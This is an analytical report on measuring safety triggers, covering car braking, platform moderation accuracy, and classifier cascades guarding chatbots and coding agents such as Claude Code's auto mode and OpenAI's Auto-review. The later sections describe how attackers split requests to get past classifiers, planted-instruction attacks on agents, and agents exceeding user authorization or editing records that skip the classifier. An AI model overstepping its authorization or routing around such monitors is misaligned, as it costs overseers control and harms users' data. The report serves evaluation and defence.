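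The Cruise figures have the same gap. NHTSA counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians in *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that closed its investigation. Five of these conflicts ended in a collision and three in an injury. Dividing five by 1,113 does not give a miss rate, because Cruise selected the reports, and nobody knows how many dangerous encounters went unreported or how many the braking trigger resolved.

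Mileage is a better denominator, but there are very few injuries to count. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, described the October crash as the company's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. NHTSA's three injuries may include other periods or vehicles. One injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between one in 0.9 million miles and one in 200 million. Narrowing that range would take many more miles or many more injuries, so anyone judging such a trigger also needs records of near misses and of every time the trigger made the car brake.

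## What content moderation shows

Investigators can reconstruct car crashes one at a time, but a large social media platform makes too many moderation decisions for that, hundreds of millions a year. Misses are still hard to count, but false alarms are easier to count than in driving because platforms can review samples of what they removed and users complain when they lose a post.

### One score, several thresholds

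Platforms commonly use a classifier's score to choose among several interventions. They remove a post at once if its score is high enough that it almost certainly breaks the rules. If the score is lower, they may show the post to fewer people, send it to a human reviewer, or both.

The cost rule gives each intervention its own threshold. Suppose that wrongly removing a harmless post is as bad as leaving up a harmful one. Suppose also that reducing a post's reach prevents 60% of the harm if the post is harmful, and is 20% as bad as a wrong removal if it is harmless. If p is the probability that the post is harmful, reducing reach is better than doing nothing when p × 0.6 > (1 − p) × 0.2, or when p is above 25%. Removal prevents the other 40% of the harm if the post is harmful, but adds the other 80% of the damage of a wrong removal if it is harmless. It is therefore better than reducing reach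 only when p × 0.4 > (1 − p) × 0.8, or when p is above 67%. The threshold for removal should be higher when the milder intervention works better.

Human reviewers can't look at everything, so the order in which they review posts matters too. Sorting by score alone would put obvious violations at the top of the queue even if few people will see them. A post with a 30% chance of being harmful and 100,000 views to come accounts for 30,000 expected harmful views, compared with 450 for a post with a 90% chance and 500 views to come.

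### What TikTok's 97.6% covers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The largest must report every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, they published their first reports in a common format in February 2026.

Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU between July and December 2025. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and TikTok said 97.6% of automated decisions were correct. If that rate applies to all 105 million automated removals, about 2.5 million were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day. In the first half of 2026, the automated share rose slightly to 94.1% of about 104 million removals. By then TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU,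 down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today.

These figures can't be compared with those for the first half of 2025, which TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives as 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy. The later total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

TikTok has also changed what it means by accuracy. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023), which covers September 2023, defined accuracy as the share of appealed removals that TikTok did not reverse, which was about 94%. The report for the following three months defined it as the share of original decisions that TikTok upheld or maintained, which was 98.6%. The choice of denominator can make a large difference. If users appeal 100 of 1,000 removals and win 30, accuracy is 70% by the first definition and 97% by the second, assuming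 that a removal nobody appeals counts as maintained.

Precision also doesn't measure how many violating videos stayed up, or how much harm the removed videos did before they came down. Of the videos TikTok removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 93.4% came down within 24 hours, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In the second quarter, TikTok took down more than 90% of the removed videos before anyone had watched them, according to Millet News' *TikTok removes more than 189M videos from platform in Q2* (2025). Somebody still saw up to 19 million of the removed videos, and a few of those could account for most of the views. Neither figure includes videos that TikTok never removed.

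TikTok's worldwide figures are another reason to think the error rate may be higher than 2.4% outside the EU. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. These figures include removals by people, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

### Accuracy figures that measure different things

The common format asks every platform for accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. The last column below is not in their paper, but it follows from the other three if a platform calculated all of them on the same cases. Every error is either a miss or a false alarm, so if b is the share of cases that break the rules,

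1 − accuracy = b × (1 − recall) + b × recall × (1 − precision) / precision,

which can be solved for b.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of cases that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
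| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Facebook's figures look like those of a classifier that checks ordinary posts, nearly all of which are harmless. Such a classifier can miss almost half of the violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. If 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules, a classifier with Facebook's precision and recall misses 48 of them and wrongly flags two harmless posts, so it classifies 99.95% of the posts correctly.

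TikTok's figures can't describe ordinary uploads, because they imply that 96% of the cases broke the rules, while TikTok removes only about 0.5% of uploads worldwide. Its recall of 93.8% is also identical to the share of violating content that its automated systems handled. It therefore seems to count only violations that were found, so the true recall could be far lower.

Two rows make no sense as they stand. Snapchat's precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, so the reported 84% must come from different cases or a different calculation. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its classifiers miss almost all violations. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms. If classifiers took all of them, a recall that low would imply some 17 billion violating items in the EU in six months, so YouTube was probably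 measuring something else. Its 98.9% accuracy isn't reassuring either, because a classifier that flagged nothing would do equally well on such cases.

Even Meta's own precision figures differ. It reported 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram under the DSA, but "more than 90%" and "more than 87%" worldwide in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The regions and periods differ, and the worldwide figures include decisions by human reviewers. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label random samples of the content Meta acted on, sometimes with two reviewers per item and a third to settle disagreements. This is a sound way to measure precision, although Meta acknowledges that the measurement does not yet cover all enforcement.

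Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public EU database, where platforms must log each moderation decision. The two sources should agree on how often platforms acted on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. Facebook's totals were within 7% of each other, but YouTube reported 30 million such actions on user content and logged 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and logged 700,000. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams prepare the two sets of data. X logged almost all its decisions as involving no automation, which they consider implausible because X made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared.

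The common format has at least made such contradictions easy to find. It also calls for results in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which could reveal that a classifier works well in English but badly in Slovak, for example. Only Facebook and Instagram supplied results for all 24 languages.

### Counting views instead of posts

Prevalence better measures the harm that moderation fails to prevent. It is the share of views that are of violating content, and Meta estimates it by sampling views and having people label the content shown. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate.

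Prevalence reflects both misses and delay because it counts views. Suppose a platform removes one harmful post after ten views and another after 50,000, and never finds a third, which gets 2,000. Counting removals would give two successes, even though the posts got 52,010 views in total, nearly all of them on the one the platform caught too late.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, or about one view in 500. If that range is a 95% interval, like the ranges Meta gives for precision, a simple random sample would need about three million views to produce an estimate that narrow. Stratified sampling can reduce the number, but measuring prevalence still takes a large sample, and estimates are least precise for the rarest kinds of content, which are often the worst.

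Prevalence depends on how much harmful material people post as well as how much the classifier misses, so it is not a miss rate. In the last quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook had been 0.15% to 0.16%. Meta attributes the later increase to events in the world, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the figure alone whether people posted more violent content or the classifier got worse.

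Measured prevalence also depends on the people who label the sample. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labeled the samples. If so, the earlier figures were too low. Meta has also begun to use AI to measure prevalence, which allows larger samples, but the AI may miss the same violations as the classifier.

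### Why a 59% reversal rate is not an error rate

Users in the EU who disagree with a platform can take the dispute to an independent body. One of these is Appeals Centre Europe, set up with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In the cases where its staff could see the content, they judged it by the platform's own rules:

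| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default. Counting these cases would raise the reversal rate to 88%, but they reflect the platform's cooperation rather than the quality of its moderation.

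Even 59% is not an error rate, because people mostly dispute decisions they believe are wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2% of the removals are mistakes. If one in 40 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, but only one in 2,000 of the rest does, there will be 500 justified appeals and 490 unjustified ones. About half of the appeals would succeed, even though 98% of the removals were correct.

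The disputes over content left up are just as selective. Three organizations that look for hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and won 68% of them. Human reviewers also made many of the platforms' decisions, so a reversal does not necessarily mean a classifier was wrong.

The platforms' internal appeals have the same problem on a larger scale. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested. The count is still useful, because nearly 50 million reversals in two years mean that platforms make many mistakes. Mistakes that users never appealed would add to the total.

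Appeals can also show where to look for errors. When users disputed removals under the rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and firearms, Appeals Centre Europe sided with them in 65 of 100 cases. When they disputed decisions to leave such content up, it sided with the platform in all 19 cases. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave content up. These results suggest that platforms may be too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech, though only a random sample could confirm this. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its disputes, most of them over hate speech in Slovak, which is a good reason to test the classifiers in that language.

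This remedy is slow. Decisions took 65 days on average, by which time a post about an election or a concert has lost its value. The decisions are also not binding. After more than 1,000 decisions on the three organizations' disputes, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

### Christchurch and the case for speed

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook's classifiers did not flag the stream. Guy Rosen, a vice president at the company, said a few days later that users had viewed the stream fewer than 200 times while it was live and that none of them had reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the stream began, 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

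Rosen explained that a classifier needs many examples to learn from, and that there were fortunately few such attacks. The classifier would also have to tell them apart from live streams of violent video games. The base-rate argument applies strongly here, because practically every live stream that looks like a shooting is harmless.

Most of the spread came afterwards. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them during upload, before anyone could see them. Blocking copies is easier than recognizing violence, because software can compare each upload with a known video. But up to 300,000 of the removed copies got past this check, often because people had edited or re-recorded the video, and the total excludes any copies that Facebook never found.

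This is the strongest case for fast automatic removal. A platform has to remove such a video before viewers start saving and reposting it, because removing the original later leaves the copies in circulation. User reports were no substitute, because the first one came after the stream had ended. If a platform waits for a report before it acts, its detection delay depends on how soon viewers report the video.

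### What YouTube's classifiers did with fewer reviewers

YouTube ran an unplanned test of the opposite risk in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home and the company let classifiers remove more videos without human review. It removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Removals more than tripled in the most sensitive areas, such as violent extremism and child safety. YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy to catch more violations.

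Users appealed fewer than 3% of the video removals, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. This is better evidence than a single reversal rate because it compares the same platform before and after a change. The rise suggests that precision fell, but it doesn't show by how much, because the people who appealed may also have changed. Successful appeals amounted to at most 1.5% of removals, but the true error rate was probably higher because many people who lose a video never appeal.

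YouTube also limited the damage from false alarms. It generally gave no strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. Strikes can lead to the loss of a channel, so the uploader of a harmless video could lose the video but was unlikely to lose the channel. Later in 2020, YouTube returned more decisions to human reviewers.

### Meta demands more confidence

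In January 2025, Meta said it would require much more confidence before removing content and would stop most of its automatic reductions in reach. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, estimated that one or two out of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. Meta's systems would continue to look for severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, Meta would usually wait for someone to report the content.

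By August 2025, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A bug briefly more than doubled the number of false alarms in late 2025, but by mid-2026 precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram worldwide.

Fewer mistakes can also result from fewer removals. Suppose that 15 of every 100 removals were wrong before the change, the middle of Kaplan's range. A 75% cut in mistakes would leave fewer than four. If precision in the United States after the change was 90%, about the same as worldwide, total removals would have fallen from 100 to about 38, and correct removals from 85 to about 34. Meta has not published the figures needed to check this for the United States, but a drop in mistakes much larger than the rise in precision implies that it removed far less.

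It is less clear whether more harm got through. Social Media Today noted that Meta was taking less action against hateful content and dangerous organizations, and argued that this meant more harm. Fewer removals don't prove this on their own, because some of the removals that stopped would have been mistakes and some of the content left up may have had few viewers. Prevalence is better evidence, and by Meta's account it stayed about the same in most areas during 2025. In the third quarter, it rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases largely to changes in how reviewers labeled the samples, an explanation outsiders can't check.

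The DSA figures show that Meta's systems miss a good deal. By Meta's own calculation, recall in the second half of 2025 was only 52% on Facebook and 73% on Instagram. There is no comparable figure from before the change, so it is unclear how much of this the higher thresholds caused. The out-of-court disputes don't make this clear either, because Appeals Centre Europe overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech, compared with 61% of Facebook's and 74% of Instagram's.

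Caution is most justified when a mistake would silence someone and a miss would do little harm, as with a rude comment. A much lower threshold makes sense for terrorism or child exploitation, so Meta was reasonable to treat severe violations differently. Its decision to abandon most reductions in reach is harder to justify, because they let a platform act quickly on uncertain cases without deleting anything. However, users may never find out that their reach was reduced and so can't appeal, a drawback that is easy to overlook when applying the cost rule.

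Better classifiers have since helped in at least one area. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large language models, which found violations that its older systems had missed. Overall precision on Facebook was "more than 90%" the previous autumn and about 91% at the end of that period, so the additional removals do not seem to have caused many more false alarms.

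## What safeguards on language models and coding agents show

Large language models can recognize violations that older classifiers miss, but running one on every message or command is slow and takes a lot of compute. Safeguards on chatbots and coding agents therefore often use a cascade, in which one classifier screens everything and a second, which uses more compute, rechecks only what the first flags.

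### How a cascade works

Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, describe an early cascade that finds faces in images. An image has about 50,000 regions to check and at most a few dozen faces. The first stage almost never missed a face, and it immediately discarded half of the regions without one. It raised false alarms on the other half, so it would have been useless as a detector by itself. The full cascade had 38 stages, but on average it ran fewer than two of them on each region.

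If the first stage takes time t₁, the second takes t₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of all cases, then

average time = t₁ + e × t₂.

If the first stage takes 0.05 seconds, the second takes 3 seconds, and 10% of cases are escalated, the average time is 0.35 seconds. The same formula gives the average amount of computation. The average is misleading for a trigger with a deadline, because a good first stage escalates nearly all dangerous cases, and those take 3.05 seconds. The time budget therefore has to cover both stages.

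A case sets off the intervention only if both stages flag it, so

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ and recall = r₁ × r₂,

where f₂ and r₂ are the second stage's rates on the cases it receives. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of dangers with 10% false alarms, and the second flags 90% of the dangerous cases it receives and 4% of the harmless ones. The cascade then has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 14.5%. The second stage can only remove alarms, so it never recovers a danger that the first stage missed.

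Test reports usually give a classifier's error rates on all cases, and multiplying those can go badly wrong, because harmless cases that fool one classifier tend to fool another. If g₂ is the second stage's false-alarm rate on all harmless cases, and ρ is the correlation between the two stages' false alarms, the share of harmless cases that both flag is

f₁g₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) × g₂(1 − g₂)).

If the two classifiers in a cascade have false alarm rates of 10% and 1% and their false alarms are uncorrelated, the cascade's false alarm rate is 0.1%. With a correlation of only 0.3, the rate is 1%, so the cascade still saves computing time but raises as many false alarms as the second classifier would alone.

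Correlated misses do less harm than independent ones in a cascade, where both stages must flag a danger to catch it. If each of two stages misses 10% of dangers, the cascade misses 19% when their misses are independent and 10% when they miss the same cases. Correlated misses do more harm when either of two safeguards alone can block an action. Two such safeguards with the same 10% miss rate together miss 1% of dangers if their misses are independent and 10% if they coincide.

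Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Two accurate models from the same developer may therefore make a poor pair of safeguards.

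Some cascades let a low-compute classifier flag or pass clear cases on its own. Kramár and colleagues call a language model only when a probe is uncertain. Their combination used the language model on less than 10% of cases and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. A cascade whose second stage must confirm every alarm cannot miss fewer attacks than that stage would alone.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

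Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The first generation had one classifier that checked the user's request and another that checked the model's answer. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the request.

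In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This made both tricks harder but required 50% more computing power, so they used cascades to reduce the computation.

In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe that checks the answer as the model writes it. The probe smooths its scores to avoid false alarms from single tokens. In training, it averages scores over 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In use, it keeps a moving average, which requires storing only one number. Training also gives the most weight to tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can treat the harmless opening words of a harmful answer as harmless.

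When the smoothed score passes a threshold, a small language model checks the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the language model, so a very confident probe can outweigh a mildly doubtful second stage. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses testers found |
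|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. In a month of shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which would have been refused in live use.

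Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first generation. This comparison overstates the new design's effect, because their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore came from other differences, perhaps in training, thresholds or traffic. The probe version refused slightly more than the two designs before it. All these figures include correct refusals, so the false-alarm rates are somewhat lower.

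The evidence on attacks is also weaker than it looks. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 of these on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. The questions and rewards changed between the tests. For the earlier cascade, experts outside the reward program found attacks that worked across the forbidden questions when the program's testers had not, so a clean result from such a program is only moderately reassuring.

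The case for combining a probe with a language model is stronger. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and a language model were less correlated than those of two language models. The mixed pair also stopped more attacks than the pair of language models, so a second safeguard seems to add most when it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. Cunningham and colleagues tuned each pair's weights on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the mixed pair.

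They also found that software bugs could let attacks through no matter how good the classifiers were. This is a coverage problem, and only tests of the whole system can reveal it.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running most commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that users had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a two-stage cascade decides instead. The first stage answers with a single token and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding. Anthropic originally used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for both stages.

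| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Both miss rates for these actions are rough because there were only 52. (A miss rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs.)

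The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms it received, but also about 11% of the correct alarms. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms per million actions and adds about ten misses. It is therefore worth using unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is probably not that bad in most coding work, but it could be for an agent that can delete a company's production database.

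In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool output, which may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent looked up the name of the job it is trying to cancel or guessed it.

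When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. False alarms do little harm because the agent can try another route, but this also gives a persistent agent several attempts. If an agent tried three versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier missed each independently with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one would get through would be 43%. Verdicts on similar commands are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

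### People clicking "approve"

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares auto mode's classifier with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

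The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers worked in an artificial environment built for the study, so they had no code or customers of their own to protect. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the permission requests mattered. People might be more careful on their own machines, or less careful when nobody is watching. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, which matters because a reviewer could have caught 100% by refusing every request.

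Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by the setting alone, and it fits how people use the product. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start with all permission requests switched off. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. People apparently review decisions that are rare and large enough to deserve attention, so a designer could reserve human approval for those.

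Asking these testers to check what the classifier had allowed would hardly have helped. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers refused six of them. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag harmless sessions in each mode.

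Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Some fixed rules still apply, such as asking the user before certain deletions of critical directories. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When the user's request is ambiguous

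An independent test in April 2026 gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similarly named jobs belong to other people. Fixed rules determined which items the user had authorized the agent to change.

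The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Of the 253 actions, 93 (37%) never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check because users can review them later, and the test environments kept their records of jobs and of stored files in that folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a file, it often edited the record directly. Nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid the classifier.

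In the accounting identity's terms, the classifier checked 64% of unauthorized actions (its coverage) and caught 30% of those, so it stopped 19% overall. Even a flawless classifier would have let through the 36% that never reached it. The gap was largest in tasks about stored files, where 78 of 84 unauthorized actions got through. Without those tasks, the overall miss rate would have been 64% instead of 81%. How common this gap is elsewhere depends on where a project keeps its important data.

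The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it checked and 32% of the authorized ones, so on these tasks its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an action was authorized. (Agents retried some blocked commands, which inflates the 32% figure.) Changing the threshold could not have fixed this, because the difference between a permitted and a forbidden action was often a fact such as who owned a job, and the classifier is not given the tool output where the agent would have found it.

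Auto mode only slightly increased the share of whole tasks that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%, or about four more tasks out of 128.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The safety organization Apollo Research tested these changes with synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks. On the unseen ones, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. These results are good evidence that the classifier has improved against attacks, but they don't show whether it now handles ambiguous requests better.

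### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. Auto-review uses a second agent to decide on requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

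The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Some of its refusals may have been correct, since people approve almost everything. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, so the drop partly reflects disagreement over which actions should be labeled as ones to block.

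Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer receives tool output, and it can occasionally look things up, according to OpenAI. This might help the reviewer identify who owns a job, but it also exposes the reviewer to instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode and Auto-review on 72 planted-instruction attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without these safeguards, 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Auto-review seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.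 The Claude system as a whole was safer in this test, but the test can't show that auto mode is the better trigger. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since then.

### Judging what a command does

A command such as "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves the state of the sandbox, runs the command with the network disabled, and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise it restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

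The most informative test used 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked for secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same language model acted as the approver throughout:

| What the approver saw | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
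| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the approver could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. Adding the observed effects helped it distinguish harmful cases from their harmless twins, which moving its blocking threshold could not do.

Showing a command's effects is not enough if the decision about them comes too late or is left to the agent. Another system, YoloFS, showed the agent the changes its command had made and let it undo them, but 35.3% of the same tasks still ended in harm. The agent often undid nothing, and it could not undo actions such as sending a password.

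Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code with either auto mode or Caper making the decisions. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the hidden-tool tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither the agent nor the classifier used an Anthropic model, so the results reflect the design of auto mode more than the product people use. Caper was built for tasks like the hidden-tool ones, so the smaller gain on the varied tasks is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

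Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about as long as the approver took without the report, and the sandbox added about half a second. That delay is acceptable for a gate on shell commands. A more serious limitation is that a sandbox can only undo what happens inside it. With the network disabled, Caper can't observe what a command would do to a remote database. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

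### Why the miss rates range from 7% to 81%

| Safeguard | Dangerous cases | Share that got through | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, after changes | Synthetic attacks | 7% | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 142 unauthorized actions | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
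| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI |
| Caper | 102 tasks with a harmful tool | 7.8% | Wu and colleagues, who built it |

Much of the range in miss rates comes from differences in the test cases. Anthropic collected its 52 real actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they are dangers that people noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. A real user's miss rate depends on the mix of dangerous actions, which none of these tests measured. If 10% were like those in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks and the rest were like Anthropic's, the miss rate would be 23%. If half were, it would be 49%.

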